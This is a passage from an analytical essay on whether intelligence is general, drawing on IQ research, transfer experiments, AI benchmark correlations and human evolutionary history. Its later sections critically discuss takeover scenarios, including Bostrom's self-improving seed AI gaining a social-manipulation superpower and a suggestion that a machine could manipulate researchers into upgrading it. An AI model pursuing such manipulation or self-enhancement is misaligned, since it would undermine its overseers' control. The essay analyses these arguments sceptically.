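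These explanations all fit a table of correlations like Spearman's, but they predict different results if someone's ability increased. If every test draws on a single underlying capacity, raising it would help with all of them. If the tests share many smaller processes, raising one would help only with the tests that use it. If abilities strengthen each other as they develop, as mutualism proposes, an improvement in one would spread slowly to the others during growth. If assortative mating explained the whole pattern, improving one ability would do nothing for the rest. The g factor is therefore good evidence that mental abilities go together in people, but much weaker evidence for a single capacity that a machine could have more of.

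### What training does to other abilities

To find out whether getting better at one task improves performance on another, researchers have to train people on the first and test them on the second. In 1901 the American psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth did this with tasks such as judging the areas of rectangles, and found that the gain was smaller when the shapes changed. They proposed that training transfers to the extent that two tasks have elements in common. On this theory, learning to drive one car should help someone drive another, but there is no reason to expect it to help them learn French.

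Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, tested this idea with three activities that supposedly make children cleverer: chess, music and working memory training. Chess players score higher on cognitive tests than non-players by about half a standard deviation (7.5 points on a typical IQ scale), and stronger players score higher than weaker ones. But clever people may be more likely to take up chess and do well at it. Sala and Gobet therefore pooled experiments that trained children in one of these activities and then measured their other mental skills and performance in school subjects.

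The choice of control group matters greatly in such experiments. Children in a passive control group carry on as usual, while those in an active one take up a different new activity. Only an active group controls for the effects of being excited by something new and expecting to improve. The table gives the average gains in standard deviations.

| Training | All studies | Against passive controls | Against active controls |
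|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.34 | – | 0.10 (one study) |
| Music | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

Sala and Gobet conclude that far transfer, meaning transfer between loosely related skills, rarely occurs. For music and working-memory training, the far-transfer gain over active controls, who do another activity instead, is too small to distinguish from zero. Working-memory training did improve performance on other memory tasks, by 0.44 standard deviations even against active controls, as Thorndike and Woodworth would have predicted.

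Researchers still dispute the result for music. Bigand and Tillmann (2022), in *Near and far transfer*, reanalysed the data from a later meta-analysis by Sala and Gobet and found a significant benefit. They argue that Sala and Gobet had excluded near-transfer results for the children who learned music but not for the active controls. The reanalysis weakens the case that the effect is exactly zero. It gives much less support to the idea that music lessons make children generally cleverer, since Bigand and Tillmann accept that far transfer is rare and leave open whether any effect of music is large enough to matter.

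A strong g factor is compatible with weak transfer. Jones compares an IQ test to ranking a hundred computers by running a variety of software on each. A computer with a faster chip runs everything faster, so the scores correlate, but installing a better spreadsheet program doesn't make video games run any better. Similarly, children with good spatial ability tend to do well at mathematics, and training can improve spatial ability, but according to Sala and Gobet, attempts to raise mathematical ability through spatial training have failed.

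Even mutualism, in which abilities help one another, needs only weak links to produce a general factor. If sixteen abilities each help every other with a strength of 0.05, the equation above implies that their final levels correlate at about 0.5 across people. But if a higher limit on one person's vocabulary raises its final level by a point, each of the other fifteen abilities rises by only a sixth of a point. Van der Maas and colleagues see it as an advantage of their model that sparse, weak interactions can produce a general factor, because psychologists observe only weak transfer.

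The transfer experiments indicate that when a person or machine has become excellent in one field through training, this is poor evidence of excellence in another, unless the two fields have a lot in common. This weakens a common argument for the range claim, but it does not refute the claim itself, which is about the effects of having more intelligence rather than the effects of practising a skill such as chess.

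### A contraption of gadgets

Some psychologists think the mind is made up entirely of specialised parts. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Steven Pinker calls intelligence "a contraption of gadgets" rather than an elixir that can solve any problem. Each gadget has, or acquires, knowledge of how to pursue certain goals in a certain domain. People come equipped to find food, make friends, charm mates and bring up children. Pinker argues that these are different problems and require different knowledge.

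Evolution gives this view some support. An animal that had to discover by trial and error which snakes are dangerous would often die before it learned, so natural selection favours brains with useful assumptions built in. More abstractly, the no-free-lunch theorems imply that a method beats others only where its assumptions fit the problem. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, observe that many species have striking abilities suited to their ecological niche but do poorly at most other things. They add that human vision requires extremely complex processing, but that it is far from clear that vision is part of the same ability as solving verbal puzzles.

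But people also do things that evolution cannot have prepared them for, such as playing chess, which is Hassabis's example. Writing is too recent for natural selection to have produced a gadget for it, yet most people can learn to read. A defender of gadgets can answer that reading uses older gadgets for vision and speech. That is plausible, but an ability to reuse old gadgets for almost any new purpose is itself quite general. Pinker's definition also allows gadgets to acquire knowledge, so much of the disagreement is about how specialised the machinery for learning is.

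Wholly separate gadgets would also leave Spearman's correlations unexplained, because there would be no obvious reason for people with a good gadget for French to have a good one for mathematics. Gadgets that share parts, as in Thomson's theory, would explain the correlations. Like the psychologist Howard Gardner, Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that intellectual skills correlate poorly in humans, but this is hard to reconcile with the evidence on the skills that mental tests measure. It may be truer of abilities such as gripping objects or responding to emotional cues, which standard tests mostly leave out.

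Pinker's point about knowledge is sound, since a quick learner who has never studied law doesn't know any law. The range claim requires general ability to help people acquire such knowledge and use it well across many fields, but not to replace it. Skills such as reading and arithmetic seem to help most with other learning. This fits Thorndike and Woodworth's theory, because so many tasks include those skills.

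### One factor in AI benchmarks

Pinker, writing before large language models were in general use, described each AI system of the time as an "idiot savant" that could hardly leap to problems it was not set up to solve. A single model can now write code, answer legal questions and prove theorems, so researchers can repeat Spearman's analysis by replacing pupils with models and school subjects with benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems.

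AI models' scores on different benchmarks correlate at least as strongly as people's scores on different tests. In *Benchmark correlations*, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, reports a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median is 0.79 for pairs of the same type, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs of different types. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a single component captures about half the variation in scores. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) puts the share at almost 70 per cent, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) puts it at 75 per cent for 156 models on ten benchmarks.

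Part of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. If psychologists tested a group of children aged four to sixteen, almost every ability would correlate with every other, because the older children would do better at everything. Epoch AI warns of the same effect in its own figures, because models released years apart will rank in much the same order on nearly any test.

The results also depend on the choice of tests. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that earlier studies of language models disagreed, with one finding three factors and another only one, and attributes this partly to too narrow a range of tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* attributes its own 75 per cent figure partly to a defect in the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing. A single scale fits even less well when people are included in the comparison.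 *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* uses four dimensions, partly because some benchmarks are trivial for humans and hard for models.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the common factor, which resemble the rival explanations of g. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate but improve together because customers want all of them and developers work on them all at once. A well-funded school might produce the same pattern by hiring better teachers in every subject.

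A small second component gives some evidence for the contingent world. Models that score high on it carry out computer tasks well but are weaker at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five are all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models did not automatically come to excel at mathematics. Epoch AI calls this evidence weak, and the component is only borderline significant. By May 2026, Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Claude's gap in mathematics might be narrowing. This doesn't help us choose between the explanations, because Anthropic could have narrowed the gap either by raising a general ability or by working on mathematics.

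### Training a model on mathematics

Training experiments are more informative. They are easier to control with models than with children because researchers can train one copy of a model and leave an identical copy alone. Many recent experiments use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. Mathematics and code suit this method because their answers are easy to check.

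Some of the gains from reinforcement learning carry over to other problems, mostly related ones. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) found transfer between mathematics and code but little to less structured domains. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), models improved at mathematics, code and science after training in other fields, but improved at logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables mainly after training on those tasks. The proposed explanation is that models have already read a great deal of mathematics, code and science, and reinforcement learning helps them use what they know. If so, some of the apparent transfer is better use of existing knowledge. The gains were also much smaller on harder tests in mathematics and code than on easy ones.

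Training on one kind of problem can also make a model worse at others. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that training on mathematics improved puzzle-solving but often made coding worse. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found steady gains on unfamiliar mathematics problems, only marginal gains in code and science, and worse results on logic puzzles in the larger models. Training models to copy worked solutions seems to be riskier than reinforcement learning. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) found that copying did more damage to performance outside mathematics, though even reinforcement learning brought only limited gains there.

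Results on puzzles may conflict because researchers started with different models. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes giving the same mathematics training to two models, Qwen3 and Gemma-3. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks their scores moved in opposite directions. Adding code to Qwen3's training made it better at code, but not at everything. These results fit Sala and Gobet's findings in children better than they fit the idea of a single ability that improves with any hard mental exercise.

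Training on a single task can produce broad ability. Early language models learned only to predict the next word of ordinary web text, yet according to Epoch AI they soon outdid specialised systems at many language tasks. But web text contains translations, arguments, recipes and computer programs, so the training overlapped with almost everything people later asked the models to do. Developers can widen that overlap by adding more kinds of problem. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* found that training on a simple mixture of domains worked as well as training on one domain, or better. A machine can therefore become broadly capable even if far transfer is weak, as long as developers keep supplying varied material. Epoch AI sees no limit in principle to this strategy, but if broad ability depends on it, developers have to pay for every improvement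 on every benchmark.

### Strange intelligence

Training a model on many things can give it broad but uneven abilities. VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts* (2026) quotes Stanford's AI Index for 2026 on models that could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad but could not reliably tell the time. That combination would be very unusual in a person, because in people these skills tend to occur together.

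Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this "strange intelligence", in contrast to the familiar human kind. Like Legg and Hutter, they define general intelligence as the ability to achieve many goals in many environments, but they reject any single scale for measuring it because the scale's weights would be arbitrary. They argue that an absurd mistake does not prove that a machine lacks general intelligence, just as optical illusions do not prove that people lack it. They add that a high IQ score does not show that a machine has the broader abilities that may go with such a score in people.

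The lesson about test scores is sound, but the argument against a single scale is weaker than it first seems. The weights given to different tasks affect how two minds rank only when each is better than the other at something. If a machine did better than every human at every task anyone cared about, it would rank higher whatever the weights. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that this will happen, and expect people to keep some advantages for as long as their minds are built differently from machines. This prediction about future systems does not follow from their point about scales. Developers may also remove machines' weaknesses one at a time.

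The weak point of the range claim is the word "every". People with more general ability do better on average at many kinds of mental tests, and so do models that score higher on a common factor. Neither pattern guarantees improvement on every task, and some of the training experiments produced a model that was better at mathematics and worse at something else. A defender can fairly reply that such a model has gained a skill and not general intelligence, but then nobody can infer a gain in general intelligence from results in one field.

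Charisma is even harder to infer from these data. IQ tests include no tasks that involve winning over a crowd, and the benchmarks with the most weight in Epoch AI's general component test science, mathematics, coding, puzzles and games. A common factor across such tests might extend to persuasion, but only tests with an audience can show whether it does.

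## Does human dominance over other animals show that intelligence is universal?

Defenders of the range claim often prefer to compare humans with other animals, a much larger contrast than those between people on mental tests or between AI models on benchmarks. Humans are weaker than chimpanzees and slower than dogs, yet they live in almost every habitat on land and have done things no other animal has come close to doing. If intelligence is the reason, it seems to help with nearly everything.

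### The argument from human history

Yudkowsky gives a vivid version of this argument in his essay "The Power of Intelligence". It has five steps:

1. For millions of years, animals competed with claws, teeth, armour and venom. Each of these worked in some niche, and none worked everywhere.
2. The ancestors of humans had no claws, armour or venom.
3. Their descendants tamed fire, cultivated wheat, wiped out smallpox with vaccines and walked on the Moon.
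4. These feats required very different tools and materials, but the same organ, the human brain, lay behind all of them.
5. So there is a single capacity that can solve problems of every kind, including kinds that our ancestors never faced.

Yudkowsky cites human dominance over other animals in reply to people who ask how an intelligent machine would get money or weapons, since humans started with neither and invented both. He also thinks we underestimate indirect ways of achieving things. Anyone who judged early humans by their soft fingers would have concluded that they could never cut stone, let alone alter DNA.

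Few critics dispute that humans did these things without claws or venom. The argument's weak point is that it infers a single capacity from a single organ. The brain also produces thirst and fear, so not everything it does is intelligence. A hospital can set bones and treat infections, but that doesn't mean one skill does both. The argument also leaves out the schools, books and thousands of years of other people's work that helped humans reach the Moon.

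Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, makes a more cautious claim. He credits humans' collective power to a loose cluster of abilities, such as planning, learning, communicating and cooperating, which people use within a culture and technology that they inherit and add to. A popular argument holds that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent. Carlsmith calls this "suggestive, but far from airtight", and points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. He adds that a single human without help or education would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

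### Explorers who starved where others lived well

Steven Pinker's account of human success gives individual reasoning a larger part. He notes in *The cognitive niche* (2010) that nearly everything an animal eats is part of another organism, which has evolved defences such as speed, shells or poison. Other predators overcome these defences by evolving over many generations, but humans can reason about cause and effect and devise a trap within a lifetime, which is too fast for the prey to evolve a response. Such reasoning also works in any habitat.

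Pinker's example is how Yanomamö hunters catch armadillos. They light a fire at one entrance to the burrow, watch where smoke comes out and seal those exits with earth. On one hunt, after digging had repeatedly missed the tunnel, a man pushed a knotted vine down it and twirled the vine while the others listened for the knot. They dug where they heard it and found the armadillo. Pinker says the hunters inherited some of this knowledge and improvised the rest.

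Pinker also offers an explanation for abilities that no forager needed. Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, thought that natural selection could not have given foragers a brain capable of philosophy. Pinker answers that people evolved mental faculties for handling objects and dealing with one another, and can apply them to abstract subjects through metaphor. If he is right, a mind adapted to hunting could also do mathematics, as we would expect if the range claim is true.

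In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) reply that Pinker overestimates what individual minds can do. They accept that people are probably smarter than chimpanzees, but argue that nobody is smart enough to work out alone how to live in even one habitat. They attribute human success to learning from others and building up knowledge over generations. If individual reasoning were enough, capable people stranded somewhere unfamiliar should be able to work out how to live there.

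Sir John Franklin's expedition was an unplanned test of this. In 1845 he set out to find the North-West Passage with two ships, three years' food and a large library. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island, in the Canadian Arctic, and everyone died of starvation and scurvy, perhaps made worse by lead from their tinned food. The Netsilik, an Inuit people whose name for the island's main harbour means "lots of fat", had found enough food to live in the area for almost a thousand years.

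To eat in winter, a Netsilik hunter had to find a seal's breathing hole under the snow, smell it to check that a seal still used it, and probe its shape with a curved piece of antler. He then placed a bit of down over the opening and stood motionless, sometimes for hours, until the down moved. He also needed a harpoon with a detachable head, and clothes that would keep him alive while he waited. Franklin's men did not learn all this in the two years they had.

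Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island, starting in 1903. He sought out the Netsilik, who taught him to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and his crew completed the first voyage through the passage. The contrast is good evidence that local knowledge mattered, but it isn't a controlled experiment, because the groups also differed in size. Franklin had more than a hundred men to feed, whereas Amundsen's crew was far smaller and the Netsilik lived in small groups. Franklin's men might not have survived there even if they had known how to hunt seals.

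Similar disasters have happened in warmer places. Robert Burke and William Wills crossed Australia in 1860–61 and ran out of food on the way back. Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success* (2016) recounts that they could not fish or hunt at Cooper's Creek and relied on fish from local people and on nardoo, a fern that is poisonous unless prepared properly. Both men died. Their companion John King survived because he made contact with the local people, according to John Kay's review of the book (2018). The BBC's *How do people learn to cook a poisonous plant safely?* also cites poor leadership, bad planning and bad luck as causes of the disaster.

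In 1854 Lieutenant Isaac Strain led 27 experienced frontiersmen into the forests of Panama. The men broke their only fishhook, failed to make working spears or canoes, and poisoned themselves with plants and a toad. Six died in a forest where the Cuna people lived comfortably and monkeys with much smaller brains thrived.

A group that already knew its habitat provides stronger evidence. In the 1820s an epidemic struck the Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland and killed many of the older people, who knew the most. Custom required burying the dead with their belongings. The survivors remembered kayaks, fishing spears and bows, but could not make them. For about forty years they could not hunt caribou, and they caught few of the fish in their streams. Then Inuit from Baffin Island arrived with the missing tools, the Polar Inuit adopted them at once, and their shrinking population began to grow.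 The survivors had been intelligent and experienced in the Arctic, and they had known what they were trying to reinvent.

### How a population can learn more than its members

Pinker's side can answer that someone has to invent the kayak first, and that everyone else can then easily copy it and benefit. Boyd and colleagues argue that easy copying by itself would not help a population adapt.

Suppose that finding the best way to hunt under current conditions gains a person 10 units, but investigating takes 4 units of effort and risk, so investigators end up with 6. Copiers avoid that effort and risk. While they are few, they mostly copy investigators and get nearly 10, so copying spreads. As it spreads, copiers increasingly copy other copiers, whose information may come from another place or an earlier climate. The average return to copying falls until it also reaches 6, and everyone is as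 well off as before anyone copied.

Culture improves on this only if it helps the population produce better information. Boyd and colleagues describe three ways it can. People can rely on their own observations when the evidence is clear and copy others when it isn't. They can start from an inherited design and make small changes, which are far more likely to help than large ones. They can also copy the most successful people, for example by combining the best hunter's way of lashing a bow with the best bowyer's way of shaping it. The resulting bow could be better than any before it, even though nobody understood why.

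Much of this can be accidental, as it was with the rudder of the Greenland kayak. When firearms arrived, hunters found that the kayak veered off course as soon as they put down the paddle to aim. In 1824 a hunter named Jens Reimer fixed a wooden plate to his stern, in imitation of a European rudder. It was noisy and tended to come loose, but younger men copied it. Their versions were even cruder, and they hid them under the water out of embarrassment, where the rudders turned out to work. Hunters improved the design over the next fifty years. Reasoning contributed, since Reimer had a clear problem in mind and tried several solutions, but nobody arrived at the final design by reasoning it out.

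People can also benefit from a practice without knowing why it works. In Fiji, pregnant and nursing women avoid certain fish that can contain toxins, and this reduces poisoning. The women agree about which fish to avoid, but give quite different explanations.

If human knowledge often grew like this, some of the achievements in Yudkowsky's argument are weaker evidence for the power of reasoning than they look. Fire and wheat may owe much to generations of lucky accidents and selective copying. The Moon landing is harder to explain this way, because engineers had no earlier trip to copy. They had to calculate the route using a theory of motion that they understood. They had inherited the theory, but causal reasoning worked here as Pinker says it does.

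### Toddlers and apes

If human success depends mainly on learning from others, young children should be unusually good at that before they are unusually good at anything else. If humans simply have more general intelligence, young children should outperform apes at everything. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested these predictions in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* by giving the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The apes lived in sanctuaries and care centres in Africa and Indonesia. The children had been talking for about a year but had not started school.

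Each participant spent three to five hours on the tests, spread over several days. The physical tasks covered space, quantities and causes, while the social tasks covered communicating, learning by watching, and understanding what others see and want. The table gives the percentage of correct responses overall and on some individual tasks.

| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
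| All physical tasks | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| Adding quantities | 64 | 69 | 61 |
| Finding a hidden reward from the noise it makes | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| All social tasks | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Solving a problem after watching a demonstration | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Pointing to get a reward | 72 | 74 | 73 |
| Working out what someone was trying to do | 85 | 59 | 56 |

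Children and chimpanzees were equally good at the physical tasks overall, but the children did about twice as well at the social ones. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans have evolved special skills for taking part in a culture, and that these skills let children acquire the rest of human thinking later.

Much of the social gap comes from one task, learning from a demonstration, which is also the task closest to learning a craft. It took only three trials but counts for a third of the social score. Without it, the children would average about 69 per cent and the chimpanzees about 49, so the children's lead would shrink from 38 points to 20 but still be large.

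Humans designed and ran the tests, which may have put the apes at a disadvantage. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies found no sign that apes do better at these tasks with partners of their own species, and that the children were shyer than the apes during the tests. They take more seriously the possibility that the special human ability may be to understand hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts, because the children were also better at judging physical causes when they did not have to handle a tool. Such an ability would be much closer to what defenders of general intelligence have in mind.

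The children's age also limits what the study can show. They were about two and a half, with most of their mental growth ahead of them, while the chimpanzees were ten on average and some were adults. The study shows that humans do not start with an equal advantage in everything, but it cannot show how much of an adult's later advantage in physical reasoning comes from culture and how much from brain maturation.

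Even if the first human advantage was narrow, it had many uses. A child who is good at learning from others can learn to hunt seals or prove theorems, depending on who teaches her. This ability also differs from charisma, because it consists of watching closely and copying well rather than attracting followers.

### Why chimpanzees fell so far behind

Yudkowsky also cited human dominance over chimpanzees as a reason to expect powerful undiscovered insights into how to build a mind. Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that culture explains the dominance without any such insight. Language made human culture more precise and easier to pass on, while free hands and wide travel gave people more use for it. Hanson also thinks that culture brings only minor benefits until it has enough support, and then brings very large ones.

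A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose each generation of a population adds one unit of know-how and passes on half of what it knows. The total will never exceed 2 units. If each generation passes on 90 per cent, the total approaches 10 units, and at 99 per cent it approaches 100. Individuals in all three populations are equally inventive, yet one population eventually has about fifty times as much knowledge as another. A huge difference in power can therefore arise without a huge difference between individual minds.

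Hanson adds that whatever appeared first in humans made the number of them the land could support grow faster, rather than immediately raising it. He would expect this from a better way of spreading innovations. A threshold would also explain why chimpanzees, though more intelligent than mice, never came to control them.

Some people point out that chimpanzees can't do even simple jobs in human society. Hanson attributes this to temperament, arguing that most animals refuse to take orders even when they are clever enough to understand them. Temperament may explain why chimpanzees don't carry and fetch for people, but not why none has learned to read a book for its own purposes.

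Yudkowsky accepts that human history had a threshold in something like communication or culture. In a published conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he warned against treating it as a one-time event, because many systems have both smooth stretches and thresholds. The warning is reasonable, but we can infer little from one past threshold about where the next one is, or whether better individual thinking would be enough to cross it.

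### Bodies and survival

Yudkowsky's picture of soft, defenceless humans leaves out some physical strengths. Gorillas are far stronger than humans but throw badly, and throwing stones lets a hunter wound an animal from a distance. Humans also sweat heavily, which helps a fit runner chase prey until it overheats. Pinker notes that grasping hands and upright walking both came before the growth of the brain. A dolphin with a human mind would have no way to light a fire, but our ancestors' hands were already free, so as they got better at imagining tools, they could also make them.

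Defenders of the claim that intelligence is universal can reply that bodies alone don't explain human success, since the ability to sweat didn't produce vaccines and chimpanzees have hands but haven't built cities. This doesn't show that brains alone explain it. Pinker himself argues that know-how, language and cooperation each made the other two more valuable. When causes multiply one another's effects, the question of how much each contributed may have no answer.

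Another objection is that more intelligent species are not generally better at surviving. Grasses and cockroaches have done very well without much intelligence, and may outlast us. A large brain also uses a lot of energy, makes birth dangerous and is easily damaged by a fall. If intelligence solved every problem of survival without these drawbacks, we might expect many more species to have evolved a great deal of it.

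However, agents can have goals other than surviving and multiplying, and the range claim is about how well intelligence serves whatever goals an agent has. Humans have often used their intelligence for purposes that do nothing for survival, such as going to the Moon. This answers the objection, but it means that cockroaches do worse than humans partly because humans chose the goals used to compare them.

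### What culture requires of a mind

The best answer to the cultural account is that culture needs minds that can learn and improve it. A mouse could not have learned anything from Franklin's library. Boyd and colleagues agree that flexible thinking matters, and they note that determined attempts to raise chimpanzees as humans have failed. Yudkowsky and Soares use "intelligence" in a broad sense that includes the ability to learn from others, so the cultural account describes how human intelligence works rather than offering a rival explanation of human dominance.

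I think this reply is fair, but it changes what the argument proves. The capacity behind the Moon landing then belongs to people with inherited knowledge that no individual mind could have produced. Defenders also credit human intelligence with creating culture, but culture may have helped to create that intelligence. *The origins of human cumulative culture* argues that most of the relevant mental abilities exist to some degree in other species, and that humans developed them further because life as foragers rewarded those who could pass on knowledge efficiently.

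Human dominance is a single case, and Pinker points out that *Homo sapiens* is too unusual for statistical tests across species to explain why it evolved as it did. Large brains, free hands, language and life in groups all came together in one lineage, so we cannot observe what any of them would have achieved without the others. Comparing species also cannot show how much an already capable person would gain from being somewhat cleverer.

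Still, the skills humans can learn support the claim that human intelligence, once it has something to learn from, is useful for a very wide range of problems. The Netsilik and the Norwegians had much the same kind of brain, and Amundsen could learn to navigate from the Norwegians and to hunt seals from the Netsilik. No other animal is known to learn such varied skills.

Human dominance gives much less support to the sufficiency claim. A list of human feats includes only problems that humans have solved. Yudkowsky suggests that greater intelligence might also cure ageing. It might, but humans have wanted to do that for thousands of years, and their record so far is no evidence that it can be done. Franklin's men starved even though they had the same general capacity as the Netsilik, who solved the same problem every winter.

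## Could a sufficiently intelligent agent imitate charisma?

Human brains worked out how to reach the Moon and also produced the speeches that won support for the trip. Defenders of the substitution claim infer that a sufficiently intelligent agent could produce such speeches too, along with whatever else makes people follow a charismatic leader. Whether it could depends on how much of charisma is something a person does, rather than something they have or other people give them.

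### The argument from the brain

The argument has three steps:

1. Charisma comes from processes in the brain.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent can model what those processes do.
3. An agent with a good enough model can work out what a charismatic person would say and do, and then do it.

In their online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that charisma comes from the brain, not the kidneys. They add that some of the processes behind it are unconscious, so charismatic people may not control what makes them charismatic. Bostrom's short essay "Superintelligence" (2009), which predates his book of the same title, similarly credits the human brain with complex social organisation as well as science and technology.

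Thirst and fear also come from the brain, so coming from the brain doesn't make charisma part of general intelligence. But this objection need not defeat the argument, because an imitator only has to work out what a process does, and the process itself need not be intelligent. The pancreas controls blood sugar without thinking, and engineers have built pumps that do part of its job. If charisma did come from the kidneys, a clever enough physiologist could study it there. The location matters much less than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest, and the argument depends mostly on its other two steps.

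The third step assumes that an agent that has worked out what to do can also do it. A defendant may know exactly when a blush would win over the jury and still be unable to blush. The second step is also harder than it looks. If charisma depends on followers considering a leader extraordinary, as Weber thought, the agent has to model the followers' brains as well as the leader's.

Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) answers people who picture AI as a nerd with no social skills. Alexander accepts that persuading people and proving theorems are different skills, but says a far greater intellect might learn persuasion too. He mentions "charming sociopaths", who win friends and followers without the usual human emotions. If he is right about them, an imitator doesn't need to feel the emotions it displays. But these sociopaths have human faces, human voices and a lifetime of practice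 on other people, so their success is weak evidence about an agent that has none of these.

### Bostrom's route through self-improvement

Bostrom argues that a system with strong AI research skills might build social skills even if it lacked them at the start, according to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's guide to chapter 6 of his 2014 book. In his scenario, researchers create a "seed AI" that helps to improve itself. It gradually becomes the main source of its own improvement, and then perhaps develops whichever of his six superpowers it still lacks, including social manipulation. To have a superpower in his sense, a system must substantially exceed the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation.

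This route avoids the problem of weak transfer. Training in mathematics seems to do little for unrelated skills, but Bostrom's machine only needs to be able to design something charming, even if its skill at research doesn't make it charming itself, much as an engineer who can't sing can build an organ.

The designer still has to find out whether each new version is better than the last. Only an audience can show whether a speech moves people, whereas a program can check a proof. Recordings of speeches, sales calls and campaigns would help, but a speech may precede a victory without causing it. To establish cause, the system would have to try different appeals on comparable groups and wait for their reactions. Bostrom's route may still be possible, but research skill alone would not be enough to complete it.

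In his review of Bostrom's book, the computer scientist Ernest Davis questions whether a large gain in intelligence would bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom compares a superintelligent machine's relation to us with a human's relation to a mouse. Davis asks what would follow if it were more like an elephant's relation to a mouse. The same doubt applies to persuasion, since an agent with a much better model of the voters may win few extra votes if most of them have already decided.

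The bootstrapping could also start with social skills. A commenter in the *Superintelligence 8* discussion on LessWrong suggests that a machine with superhuman social skills could get human researchers to improve its other abilities.

### Words and delivery

Charisma has at least four parts: what a person says, how they say it, their face and body, and their standing. Thinking helps with all four, but not equally.

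The verbal part of charisma is the easiest for an intelligent agent to imitate. In *Can Charisma Be Taught?*, Antonakis, Fenley and Liechti (2011) classify nine of the twelve charismatic tactics as verbal. These include metaphors, stories, contrasts, lists, and expressions of moral conviction and of confidence that people can meet high expectations.

The researchers cite an analysis of nomination speeches by American presidential candidates from 1916 to 2008. Candidates' use of these tactics helped predict who won, even after accounting for the state of the economy. The analysis covers only 24 elections, so the finding is suggestive at best.

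Software can already recognise the tactics. *Harnessing Large Language Models* (2024) describes a language model trained to find them in text, with a reported accuracy of 98.96 per cent. Accuracy can overstate how good a detector is, because if each tactic were rare, a detector that always answered "no" would also score well. Recognising a metaphor is also easier than choosing one that suits the occasion. One student in Antonakis's classes chose badly when he compared his company to an eagle that had lost a wing to a gunshot and would carry on flying with the other.

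Delivery, which consists of gestures, facial expressions and an animated voice, can also go wrong. Another student tried to use his hands and ended up jabbing a finger at his notes almost constantly. In 2010 Phil Davison, who was seeking the Republican nomination for treasurer of Stark County, Ohio, used many of the twelve tactics in one speech, but so violently that reporters called it "crazed" and "berserk". Someone who knows the tactics still needs judgement about when and how much to use them, which general intelligence might supply.

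### What training can change

Antonakis and colleagues tested whether adults could learn these tactics deliberately. Their first experiment involved 34 middle managers at a large Swiss company. They randomly chose half for training and kept the rest as a control group, which they trained later. The trained managers attended a five-hour workshop with film scenes and practice speeches, read feedback from their colleagues, and wrote a plan for improvement that they discussed with the trainer. They also took home recordings of speeches by Martin Luther King and Jesse Jackson. Each spent at least 30 hours on the programme, including practice.

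About ten colleagues rated each manager's charisma a month before the workshop and again three months after it. The researchers told these colleagues that the second round was to check whether leadership patterns were stable, and asked the trained managers not to mention the training. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 0 to 4.

| Group | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained managers | 2.46 | 2.99 | 0.53 |
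| Control group | 2.49 | 2.88 | 0.39 |

Most of the trained managers' gain therefore did not come from the training. Antonakis and colleagues suspect that managers in both groups behaved better because they expected a second rating. The questionnaire's response scale also changed between the two rounds, which could have raised both averages. The remaining difference was statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for each manager's earlier rating, and they estimated it at 0.47 standard deviations.

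The training also led colleagues to see the managers as more typical leaders, more competent and more likeable. It had no clear effect on how easily the managers gained colleagues' trust or influenced others. With only 34 managers, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, but trust and influence matter most to someone who wants followers.

In the second experiment, 41 business students each filmed a four-minute speech announcing unpopular decisions to an imaginary staff. They then spent 80 to 90 hours on leadership development, including a 20-hour course. Six weeks after the first filming, they gave the speech again, wearing the same clothes and making the same main points. Trained coders who did not know the experiment's purpose found that the average speaker used 24 per cent of the twelve tactics before training and 48 per cent afterwards.

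This experiment had no control group, so some of the improvement could have come from giving the same speech twice. To estimate how much, Antonakis and colleagues also measured skills they had not taught, such as clear pronunciation and a sensible structure. These improved too, and after allowing for them, the standardised effect of training on the use of the tactics fell from 0.57 to 0.35. The researchers regard the lower figure as a minimum, because learning the tactics may have improved the other skills.

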